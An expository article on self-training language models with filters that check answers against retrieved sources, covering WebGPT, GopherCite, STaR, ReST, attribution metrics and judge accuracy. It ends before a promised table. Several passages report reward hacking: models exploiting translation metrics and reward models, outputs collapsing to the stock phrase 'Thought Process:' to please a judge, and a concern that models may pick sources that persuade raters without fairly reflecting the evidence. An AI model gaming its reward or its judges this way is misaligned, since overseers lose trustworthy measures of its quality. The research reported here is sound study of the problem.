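# Checking answers against retrieved sources before a language model is trained on them

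## How a model can learn from its own answers, and what retrieval adds

Self-training means training a model on answers it produced itself, usually after a filter has removed the bad ones. Developers improve an existing language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They use self-training because good examples are slow and expensive for people to write, while a model can produce thousands of candidate answers at little cost. Many of those answers will be wrong, so the success of self-training depends almost entirely on the filter, the test that decides which answers enter the training data.

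In mathematics and programming such tests are easy to automate, because a script can compare a result with an answer key or run a program to see whether it works. Questions of fact rarely come with a similar test, so since the early 2020s researchers have tried a substitute. They retrieve documents from a search engine or a fixed collection, check whether the documents support the answer, and train only on answers that pass. A passage supports a statement if the passage, taken as true, is enough to establish it. Support is therefore close to truth but not the same, and a false answer can pass because a source contains the same error.

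### The loop

Developers start with a set of questions and have the model answer each one several times. A language model picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so the answers differ. The filter passes some and rejects the rest. The developers fine-tune the model on the answers that passed, then have the new model answer the questions again.

A model can learn from answers it was already able to write because it may give them only some of the time. Suppose a model gives the right date for the opening of the Suez Canal (1869) in three samples out of ten, and otherwise usually gives 1859, the year digging began. If the filter works, the training data contain only the 1869 answers, and fine-tuning moves probability from the wrong date to the right one. The loop does nothing for a question that the model gets wrong every time.

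The idea has roots in board games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) used a method they called expert iteration to play the game Hex. A slow "expert" ran 10,000 simulated games before choosing a move, while a fast "apprentice", a neural network, proposed a move at once. They trained the apprentice to predict the expert's moves, then used it to steer the expert's search towards promising moves. This made the expert stronger, which gave the apprentice better moves to copy. A search steered by the network won 97% of its games against the same search without it.

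Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the loop to language models, with an answer key in place of the tree search. Their model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer. They kept the reasoning whenever the answer matched the key, fine-tuned the original model on what they had kept, and repeated this until performance stopped rising. On a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trained model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times as large. For questions the model never solved, they showed it the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led there, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. When Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Beyond Human Data*, they got many more solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning, which a filter that checks only the final answer does not remove.

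A model can learn from its own answers without an answer key. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) filtered machine translations with a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which outputs human raters prefer. They generated a batch of translations, fine-tuned the translation model on those that scored above a threshold, and raised the threshold several times before generating the next batch. They point out that the method needs only a way to sample outputs and a way to score them. It will therefore run even with a score that measures quality badly. In their side experiments, a reinforcement learning algorithm quickly exploited flaws in two standard translation metrics, so scores could rise while the translations got worse.

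Singh and colleagues reduced this to a cycle of sampling answers, filtering them by pass or fail, and fine-tuning on those that passed. On competition mathematics and programming, their models improved more when trained on their own filtered solutions than on solutions written by people, although the gains shrank after a couple of rounds.

### Help for the teacher

Expert iteration suggests a more general view of the loop, in which the training data come from a system that is better than the model because it combines the model with something else. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, built a training method called iterated amplification on this idea. In the amplification step, a person breaks a question that is too hard to answer directly into subquestions, passes these to copies of the current model, and assembles the replies.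 The model then learns to predict the assembled answer in one step. This is distillation, which means training a model to give directly the answers that a slower or better-equipped process reached. The improved model then helps the person produce slightly better answers, and the model trains on those in the next round.

Iterated amplification has no outside measure of success like the rules of Hex, which determine who won. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits the question and combines the parts. The evidence for the method in the 2018 paper is encouraging but narrow. Christiano and colleagues tested it on five toy problems, such as finding distances in a graph, with a scripted procedure in place of the person. The model learned to solve them almost as fast as it did when trained on the correct answers. The researchers say explicitly that this provides no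 evidence about whether people can break up messy real questions.

Retrieval helps in a different way. A model that can search, read a passage and compare it with a draft answers some questions better than the same model can closed-book, meaning without any documents. Asked closed-book when the Suez Canal opened, the model answers 1859 more often than not. With an encyclopedia entry that gives the correct year, 1869, the model, a second model or a person can reject the drafts that say 1859. Training the model on the remaining drafts gives it some of that advantage when it answers closed-book.

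Training passes on only some of the advantage that search gives a model, and only on questions where search helped. Anthony and colleagues observed that the strength of the expert, here the model with search, limits what the apprentice, the model being trained, can reach in any one round. For factual questions, this limit applies to each question separately. If the search finds nothing useful, the apprentice has no improvement to learn, and if it finds a mistaken page, the expert may be worse than the model alone.

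### Why not use an answer key?

Singh and colleagues chose mathematics and code because a program can mark the outputs right or wrong. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran the loop on answers with citations in *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving*. They note that their task lacks the precise feedback that makes self-training work so well in mathematics. Answer keys for factual questions exist mainly for benchmark questions with short answers, and nobody has one for a question like why the Western Roman Empire fell. Even for science questions that have reference answers, automatic comparison becomes unreliable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science, largely because a correct answer can be phrased in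 so many ways.

Gains from training a model on questions whose answers are easy to check may not carry over well to other tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that models trained against a correctness checker scored about 65 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, whether the training questions came from mathematics or from the wider web. Models trained with a reward model on chat requests scored 79. This evidence is indirect, because the benchmark measures how good answers seem to a judge rather than whether they are true, but it fits the general pattern that a model trained on its own filtered answers learns what the filter tests for.

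Another option is to have the model grade its own answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes the main problem as noise from small models, which mislabel solutions and give inconsistent verdicts that contaminate the training data. Asking for the verdict several times and accepting only near-unanimous approval helps with inconsistency, but it does much less to catch mistakes the model makes consistently. A model that has learned 1859 as the opening date will tend to give that date as its answer and approve it as the judge.

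A retrieved document does not depend on what the model has learned, and it makes the judge's job easier. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe one of the first systems to have people judge answers by quoted evidence in *WebGPT*. They argue that it is much easier to assess how well sources support a claim than whether an arbitrary claim is true, and easier to write down an unambiguous procedure for doing so. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) present a similar system, GopherCite, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, but they caution in the abstract that "not all claims supported by evidence are true."

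### How clean are the data?

Any imperfect filter lets some wrong answers through, and elementary probability gives the damage. Let p be the share of sampled answers that are true, t the share of true answers that the filter accepts, and f the share of false answers that it accepts. Then the share of true answers in the accepted data is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 60 of 100 sampled answers are true, and the filter accepts 54 of the 60 true answers and 10 of the 40 false ones. The acceptance rate is then 0.9 for true answers (t) and 0.25 for false ones (f). The training data contain 64 answers, of which 54, or 84%, are true. Some of the 10 false answers were accepted because the check misread a passage, and others because the passage itself was wrong.

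The formula can also be written in terms of odds. Before filtering, the odds that an answer is true are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The filter multiplies them by t/f, here 3.6, which gives 5.4 to 1. The filter's effect on purity therefore depends only on this ratio. A checker that never accepts a false answer gives perfectly clean data however bad the model is, even if it rejects many good answers. Rule-based checkers for mathematics come close to this. Gupta and Joshi cite one that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a standard test and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same test accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. If 60% of the sampled answers were true, that judge would leave data that are 79% true.

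The accuracy of the accepted data also depends on how often the model's answers are true before filtering. On harder questions, where only 20 answers in 100 are true, the answers accepted by the filter from the example would be 47% true, so the model would train on more false answers than true ones.

Sampling more answers does not reduce the proportion of accepted answers that are false. A thousand answers yield 540 true and 100 false acceptances instead of 54 and 10, which is the same proportion. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this point about systems that keep sampling until an answer passes. If the checker is imperfect, no amount of computation can raise their accuracy above a certain limit.

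Repeating the check doesn't necessarily help either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a counterexample in which 40% of the answers are correct to begin with. Of the correct answers, 90% always pass the check and the rest never do. Of the wrong answers, 60% pass three times out of four and the rest hardly ever do. After a single check, 56% of the accepted answers are correct. If the check is run many times and the majority verdict is used, the wrong answers that usually passed now always pass, and the figure drops to 50%. Repetition removes random errors but makes systematic ones more consistent, including those caused by a false statement repeated on a popular web page.

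If the fine-tuned model simply reproduced its training data, it would start a second round at 84%, and the same filter would raise that to 95%. But f, the share of wrong answers that pass the filter, would probably rise, because the errors in the training data are ones this filter passes, and fine-tuning makes them more common. There is some evidence of the general effect. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker, working without reference answers, whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model under test got stronger. If the filter in the example also rejected only 17% of wrong answers (f = 0.83), the second round would raise the 84% only to about 85%.

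### Four uses for one check

A support check returns a verdict, and developers can use that verdict in four ways. The same mistake costs something different in each.

Developers can also use the scores at run time, without any training. The system samples n answers and returns the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n. The best version of WebGPT did this with 64 answers per question. This takes a lot of computation because every question needs n answers, but a mistake reaches only one reader and doesn't change the model.

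They can use it to choose training data, as in the loop above. This is usually called rejection sampling fine-tuning, and GopherCite was first fine-tuned this way. The model is then trained on any wrong answer that was accepted. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured the effect for programming problems by fixing the number of accepted programs and varying how many were correct. Entirely correct data raised the model's score by 7.4 percentage points, half-correct data by 3.6 and quarter-correct data by 1.9, so the gain was roughly proportional to the share of correct programs. Wrong rejections did almost no harm. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem, and filling the quota from the rest, made no measurable difference.

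That second finding probably does not fully apply to support checks, because Zhou and colleagues kept every problem represented in their data. With a support check, when the search finds no document that states the answer, all the true answers to that question fail and the question drops out of the data. The remaining questions will lean towards subjects that people have written about at length.

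A third use of the verdicts is to label the data without discarding any of it. Developers write each verdict into the training text beside the answer, so the model also learns from answers that failed the check and learns to produce verdicts itself. Self-RAG (2023) is trained this way. If the check wrongly accepts an answer, the model learns both the wrong answer and the wrong judgement that a passage supports it.

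Finally, the verdict can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model shifts towards answers that score well. Wrong rejections now do harm, because training pushes the model away from correct answers. When Zhou and colleagues switched to this setting and withheld the reward from a quarter of the correct programs, 61% of the model's own attempts were actually correct, compared with 70% under a clean reward. False acceptances create a new danger if the model can produce them reliably. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge tended to approve stock openings, and by the end of training 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:". A support check may be harder to exploit, but it could still favour vague sentences because they are easier to support than exact ones.

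## People judge answers by their quoted evidence: WebGPT and GopherCite

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) are systems that answer questions using web pages found through a search engine, and attach passages copied from those pages to each answer. Paid raters judge each answer alongside its passages, and the developers use the judgements to improve the system. Both projects rest on the premise that it is easier to judge whether the passages support an answer than whether the answer is true.

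In *GopherCite*, DeepMind's announcement of its system, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked the underlying language model, Gopher, how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher named three years, 1932, 1936 and 1980. A rater could catch the mistake only by knowing some Olympic history or looking it up. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gives 1932 and 1980, so the rater only had to read the passage to check the answer.

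### Why support is easier to judge

Claims in a paragraph-length answer are hard to check without sources when they are technical, subjective or vague. Nakano and colleagues argue that raters also agree more often when they compare claims with source passages. Disagreement between raters raises the cost of training, because training then takes more labels. Users can also trace an answer back to its sources.

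OpenAI makes the same case in its announcement of WebGPT, but expects citations to stop being enough once models can pick sources that raters will find convincing, whether or not they reflect the evidence fairly. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on GopherCite, put the case more bluntly in AXRP's podcast interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022). He called it "stupid" to show someone a bare answer to a question like how long George Washington lived and ask whether it is correct.

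The argument is convincing, but neither team measured how much more often raters are right, or agree, when they have the quotes. WebGPT's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They were comparing whole answers rather than single claims, so these figures are weak evidence of how well raters judge whether a source supports a claim. Nakano and colleagues also found that raters had trouble spotting subtle made-up details, even with the references available.

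The two teams also defined support differently. OpenAI's raters judged how trustworthy each source was, and counted a claim as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge. DeepMind showed its raters the title of the page but not its address, and told them not to look anything up and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. A false statement from a poor website could therefore fail under OpenAI's rules and pass under DeepMind's. However, a DeepMind rater who happened to know that an answer was false had to mark it unsupported, regardless of the quote.

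### How WebGPT works

OpenAI fine-tuned its language model GPT-3 to operate a text-only web browser. At each step the model receives a written summary that includes the question, the visible part of the current page and its own past actions. It replies with a command to search with Bing, follow a link, scroll, go back, find a phrase on the page or quote from it. The quote command works only if the quoted text occurs on the page, and the browser then stores the extract with the page's title and domain. When the model stops browsing, or runs out of actions or of room for quotes, it receives the question and the stored quotes and writes its answer from them.

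GPT-3 had not been trained on these commands, so contractors first demonstrated how to use them by answering questions in a graphical version of the same browser. OpenAI recorded 6,209 of these demonstrations. Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors also made 21,548 comparisons, choosing the better of two model-written answers to the same question. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for a total of just over 5,000 hours.

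For each comparison, contractors rated the sources, marked how well the evidence supported each claim, and then gave an overall verdict. Their instructions put unsupported information first among the criteria, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question, added anything helpful and was coherent. But OpenAI trained only on the overall verdict, reduced to better, worse or equal. When the researchers tried having the model predict the detailed marks as well, its accuracy did not improve significantly. WebGPT's filter therefore selects for the answers raters prefer overall, and support is one large factor in that preference.

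Training began with behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to imitate the demonstrators' commands and answers. The researchers then trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. It gives each answer a score r, scaled so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater will choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A one-point lead means raters should prefer answer A about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead about 88%.

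OpenAI used these scores for reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), adding a penalty for drifting too far from the cloned model. It also used them for best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of 4, 16 or 64 answers from the cloned model to each question.

The best version of WebGPT chose among 64 answers from the largest model. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. A model that only imitates the demonstrators would not be expected to pass 50%, so the comparisons probably account for the difference, although Nakano and colleagues note that imitation can also smooth out some human inconsistency. WebGPT's answers beat the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. For that test, OpenAI removed the citations, hired new contractors and gave them only brief instructions, so the result does not depend on raters preferring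 answers with citations.

### Why choosing beat training

Best-of-64 worked better than reinforcement learning. Raters preferred its answers to those of the plain cloned model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods gave little improvement over best-of-64 alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. Sampling 64 answers uses more computation. Search results are unpredictable, and a system that makes 64 attempts can visit many more pages and identify the useful ones afterwards. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning. It may have over-optimised the reward model by finding answers that scored well because of the reward model's mistakes. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from cloned and best-of-n models, so it may have been less reliable on the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning produced.

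Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this effect closely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Schulman and Hilton had also worked on WebGPT. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers treated a large reward model's scores as the truth instead. They trained smaller reward models on labels from the large one, then optimised against the smaller models. As a smaller model's score rose, the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

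They describe the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in units called nats. For best-of-n the true score follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly the reward model's mistakes eat into it. The score peaks at d = α/2β and declines after that. For reinforcement learning the last term is β log d instead of βd. More comparisons improved the true score and reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

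Best-of-n stays close to the original model. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 3.2 nats for 64 answers, while OpenAI stopped the largest WebGPT reinforcement learning run at about 12. The gap seems consistent with over-optimisation, though Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by this distance, because much of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect any score. In their experiments, reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher true score than best-of-n. Over-optimisation alone therefore doesn't explain why reinforcement learning did worse than best-of-n in WebGPT, and the benefit of trying many web pages may have mattered as much.

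Newer work asks how far a given number of comparisons allows a model to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified setting in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality, K is the permitted divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, a formula of this shape fitted the results closely for both best-of-n and a gradual reweighting of the model's answers.

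With WebGPT's 16,000 comparisons, the second term is at most 10.4 nats, even on the generous assumption that every comparison is relevant to every question (p = 1). By this rough measure, the reinforcement learning run had moved further than the number of labels justified. The limit grows logarithmically, so paying raters for twice as many comparisons would raise it by only 0.7 nats.

WebGPT did not complete the self-training loop. OpenAI used the winning answers only at run time and never fine-tuned the cloned model on them.

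### GopherCite trains on what passes

DeepMind fed approved answers back into GopherCite's training. GopherCite's search is simpler than WebGPT's because it sends the user's question unchanged to Google and gives the model long extracts from the pages returned. The model then writes a single string containing a claim, the title of a document and a quote from that document, separated by reserved markers.

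A small program enforces the format as the model writes. The model can use any words in the claim, but the program only lets it write a title that matches a retrieved document and a quote that appears word for word in those documents. This method, called constrained sampling, prevents invented quotes, so raters can concentrate on whether the quote supports the claim.

The order of the parts has a consequence. The probability of a response factors into

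P(claim, quote | question, documents) = P(claim | question, documents) × P(quote | claim, question, documents)

so the model commits to a claim before it selects the evidence, whereas WebGPT collects its quotes first. The model has read the documents by then, but Menick and colleagues make no attempt to guarantee that the quote is the reason for the claim.

They also used no human demonstrations. Instead, they gave the unmodified Gopher model a few worked examples, had it produce tens of thousands of candidate answers with quotes, and asked raters which were good. They kept about 5,000, all rated both plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and supported (the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true).

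Some of GopherCite's later answers show why both tests are necessary. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit that do, and quoted a page with the same statement. Raters marked the answer supported but not plausible, because it did not explain why. Asked for a West Yorkshire town on the River Aire with a rugby league team, it correctly named Castleford, but the quote mentioned only the team. Raters marked this answer plausible but not supported. These rules keep correct answers with incomplete quotes out of the training data.

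The researchers fine-tuned the model on the approved answers for only 60 steps, because they wanted to teach it the format while keeping the variety of the original model's answers. The pool of approved answers had grown to 13,736 by the end of the project, and training used 5,151 of them. After fine-tuning, the model produced exact quotes about 75% of the time even without the program that enforces exact quoting.

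The researchers then trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on 33,242 pairs of answers to predict both which answer raters preferred and whether an answer was supported and plausible. Like the raters, the model had only the quote, not the rest of the page. The researchers built 5,817 of the pairs automatically, without raters, from FEVER, a collection of claims that people had already checked against Wikipedia. For example, one pair might give "yes" and "no" as answers to the same question with the same quote, while another might give the same answer twice, once with a real quote and once with random sentences. When the researchers checked 50 of these automatic pairs by hand, they agreed with the label 87% of the time.

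DeepMind used the reward model for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, had raters judge answers from the improved models, and then repeated the process with the larger data set. It did this four times with short-answer questions and twice more with ELI5 questions, which need explanations.

### How much each step helped

DeepMind tested GopherCite on 115 short factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and on 121 ELI5 questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters judged both supported and plausible. The margins of error are 6 to 8 points.

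| Version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher with worked examples and enforced quotes | not tested | 20.7 |
| Fine-tuned on approved answers, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Fine-tuned on approved answers, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| After reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for ELI5) | 74.8 | 66.9 |

DeepMind reports the best scores, 80% and 67%, as its main results. For comparison, the answers and evidence paragraphs that come with Natural Questions scored 83.5%.

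Training on approved answers raised the share of good answers on ELI5 from 20.7% to 36.4% when the model wrote one answer per question. Part of that gain came from learning to choose quotes. The unmodified model reached 42.1% when a text-matching program chose its quotes, although that version also drew eight samples per question and used the match to pick one.

Choosing among 64 answers added about 30 points on Natural Questions and 21 on ELI5, more than fine-tuning did. The fine-tuned model could write a good answer to most of the short questions, but often failed on a single try. Much of what the system learned from the raters was therefore in the reward model, and users benefited from it only when the system generated 64 answers to each question.

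Reinforcement learning improved single answers by about 10 points on both sets. When the best of many samples was chosen, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored lower than the fine-tuned model on Natural Questions, though the difference was within the uncertainty, and higher on ELI5. Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning had made the answers too similar. Choosing the best of 64 samples gains little if they are nearly the same, and on Natural Questions the gain from choosing fell from 30 points before reinforcement learning to 14 after it. The mix of training questions may also have contributed, since there were four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions.

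GopherCite also showed signs of over-optimisation. On ELI5, the share of plausible answers fell as the reinforcement-learned model generated more candidates, which suggests that the reward model was increasingly selecting answers that it scored highly but people didn't like. DeepMind therefore used 16 candidates there instead of 64. It apparently chose that number using results on the same test questions, so the 67% may be slightly too high.

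None of these figures measures accuracy. When the AXRP interviewer asked how many of the supported and plausible answers were correct, Irving said he thought false ones were quite infrequent but that the team had not computed a good estimate. Both systems sometimes quoted sources in support of false answers to questions written to invite popular misconceptions.

### Declining to answer

GopherCite can also use the reward model's score to decide when not to answer. It picks its best answer, then replies "I don't know" if that answer's score is below a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of answers but increases the share that are good. When DeepMind set it so that the system declined 30% of the questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to over 90% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to over 80% on ELI5. The reward model's scores worked better for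 this than the language model's own probabilities.

Of 100 short questions, GopherCite answers about 80 well and 20 badly when it attempts them all. If it attempts only 70 and gets 90% of those right, it gives 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, so it avoids 13 bad answers but loses 17 good ones. The trade-off is better on ELI5, where declining to answer some questions avoids about 19 bad answers and loses about 11 good ones.

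The threshold roughly doubles the ratio of good answers to bad on both sets. That is a modest effect for a filter, but the reward model has already chosen each answer from a pool of candidates, so the bad answers that remain are ones it scored above the alternatives. This makes them hard for it to filter out.

A threshold like this could also decide which answers enter the training data, with no rater involved. It would favour questions that the model already answers well and whose answers fit in one short quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". The claim is true, but hardly any page would state it, so a system that must quote a passage has no evidence to give for it.

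### The work left to people

GopherCite removed the need for people to write demonstrations and used a program to check that quotes were genuine. People still did most of the judging. They approved the answers used for fine-tuning and compared the 27,425 pairs that did not come from FEVER. In the main tests, at least three people rated each answer.

The researchers also had to find suitable raters. In the first round, they judged 20 comparisons themselves, gave the same comparisons to 100 people, and kept the 24 who agreed with them at least 85% of the time. Three more rounds brought the group to 113, and all the human ratings used for training came from this group. The "supported" labels in GopherCite's training data therefore reflect the judgment of people who tend to agree with the researchers. Irving told AXRP that the process takes a lot of work, and that writing the full instructions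 for raters is a research task in itself.

This selection and training probably matter a great deal, because people who were neither selected nor trained may not check the evidence at all. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public who compared answers from AI systems that could search the web. Users favoured answers with more citations. In a sample of 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (coefficient 0.285), but irrelevant citations were associated with them almost as strongly (0.273). These are only correlations, and users were voting on whole answers to their own questions. Still, training a reward model on such votes would do little to make it prefer citations that support the claim to ones that don't.

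Experts with access to the sources behave differently. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 researchers' choices between pairs of answers to scientific questions. An answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen for each standard deviation by which its citations outnumbered its rival's. An answer that drew on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to be chosen. The study did not test whether the citations supported the claims, so we can't conclude from it that the experts checked them.

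Hou and colleagues also gave the same pairs to four language models, which could not open the sources. All four rewarded variety in the citations about three to four times as strongly as the experts did.

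## Replacing the human judge: automatic tests of whether a source supports a claim

Human raters are too slow and expensive to filter training data on a large scale. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of about $15 an hour for around 15 checked examples, based on a human study of AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023). At a dollar a claim, checking 10,000 five-sentence answers would cost $50,000, and a self-training loop requires new verdicts in every round. Researchers have therefore tried to build programs that reach the same verdict as a careful rater. They first need a fixed definition of support, since raters for WebGPT and GopherCite used different ones.

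### What counts as support

Most later work uses the definition of attribution from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which is called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. Its core test is that a statement s is attributable to a passage P if a typical reader would agree that "According to P, s".

The reader can only apply this test after working out what s means. Suppose a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence without knowing who "he" is and which date is meant. Rashkin and colleagues therefore test a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but makes sense without the conversation, here "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". They call it the explicature.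 A sentence is AIS if it meets four conditions:

1. The system provides, along with the sentence, one or more specific parts P of a collection of documents.
2. A reader can understand the sentence, given the conversation so far and the time of writing.
3. The explicature is a standalone proposition, which means a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only the time.
4. A typical reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P" followed by the explicature.

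A passage with Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) passes, although the reader has to subtract to get his age. A harder case is a passage that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. It supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that these films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues tell raters to be strict and to fail a sentence that changes a small detail or leaves out important context, but they accept that background knowledge varies from person to person.

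Raters answer two yes/no questions: whether they understand the sentence, and whether the source fully supports it. They see the source only after answering the first. Rashkin and colleagues found this order crucial, because people who can see the source tend to fill in what an unclear sentence leaves out. They deliberately left the source's accuracy out of their definition, and recommend measuring source quality separately.

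### An entailment model in place of the rater

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis follows from the premise. When the premise is the passage and the hypothesis is the claim, that probability serves as a support score.

*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) gathered 11 data sets in which people had marked whether a text agreed with its source, and compared 12 automatic methods on them. It measured each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Guessing gives 50%. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters averaged 81.5% on nine of the data sets, compared with 63.8% for a simple count of shared words. Scores dropped when the source was longer than about 200 words. The best methods also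 missed subtle errors. For example, all of them accepted the statement that "philately" is a French word, although the source describes it as the English version of a French word.

"TRUE" has since become the usual name for a second model of the same size, trained on a mixture of entailment, fact-checking and paraphrase data. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) used it to automate the AIS test in *Attributed Question Answering*. Their systems answered short factual questions and cited a Wikipedia paragraph as evidence for each answer. An answer passed if the model gave at least a 50% probability that the paragraph supported it. Five trained raters also judged each answer. Across systems, the model's average scores correlated with the raters' averages at 0.96.

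That result is impressive for comparing systems, but it is a poor guide to how well the test would work as a filter. Averaging a thousand verdicts cancels out errors in both directions, whereas a filter acts on each verdict separately. When Bohnet and colleagues compared the scores question by question, the correlation was much lower and varied between systems.

Bohnet and colleagues also used the model to choose the evidence, taking the highest-scoring of 50 retrieved paragraphs. For a system that wrote its answer first and then looked for a supporting paragraph, this raised the share of answers that raters found supported from 55.6% to 59.0%. Raters found support less often than the automatic scores predicted, because choosing the highest score favors paragraphs that the model has mistakenly scored too high. Bohnet and colleagues therefore did not report automatic scores for systems that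 used the model as a component. Huang and colleagues did not take this precaution with START, their self-training system.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Longer answers make several claims and may cite several passages for each. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark with two citation scores for such answers. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statement.

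Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the entailment model (TRUE) finds that text P supports statement s, and 0 otherwise. Let C be the passages cited for s, joined into one text. Then

recall(s) = 1 if s has at least one citation and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

A citation c is irrelevant if it does not support the statement by itself and the other citations support the statement without it:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

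precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

An answer's citation recall is the average of recall(s) over its statements, and its citation precision is the average of precision(c) over its citations. The following answer has three sentences and four citations.

| Statement | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Suez Canal opened in 1869. | A gives the date; B describes the port of Alexandria | 1 | A 1, B 0 |
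| Digging began in 1859. | C gives the year | 1 | C 1 |
| The canal has no locks. | D describes a canal without locks | 1 | D 1 |

Citation recall is 3/3, or 100%, and citation precision is 3/4, or 75%. Suppose the last sentence instead reads "The canal is 193 km long and has no locks", but passage D doesn't give the length. The sentence gets no partial credit for the claim about locks, which D supports, so recall falls to 2/3. Precision falls to 2/4, because every citation for an unsupported statement scores 0.

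The formula can also reject a citation that gives partial support. If the answer also cited a passage E with both facts, the formula would label D irrelevant because E alone is enough. Human raters accept a citation that partly supports a supported statement. This difference helps explain why the automatic verdicts matched theirs 85% of the time for recall but only 78% for precision.

Gao and colleagues also used citation recall to select answers, which is close to using it as a filter. They sampled four ChatGPT answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, human-judged recall rose from 74.7% to 79.3%, while the automatic score rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, so the gain in human judgments was only about half as large. On ELI5 the gains were closer, at 8.9 points in human judgments and 10.2 in the automatic score.

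Selecting answers for support made them better supported but no more correct. In the full tests, the share of reference answers they contained went from 40.4% to 40.2% on the ambiguous questions, and the share of reference claims they covered on ELI5 went from 12.0% to 11.4%. A system that copies the top search result and cites it can also get nearly perfect citation scores on ALCE, so Gao and colleagues measure fluency and correctness separately.

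### How often the judges are right

*AttributionBench* combines seven collections of human verdicts on whether evidence supports a claim, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Even after training on 13,000 of these examples, the best models scored only about 80% on average. The next table shows the percentage of supported and of unsupported claims accepted by two judges without that training, TRUE and GPT-4 (which reasoned before answering). The percentages are calculated from the error rates that Li and colleagues report.

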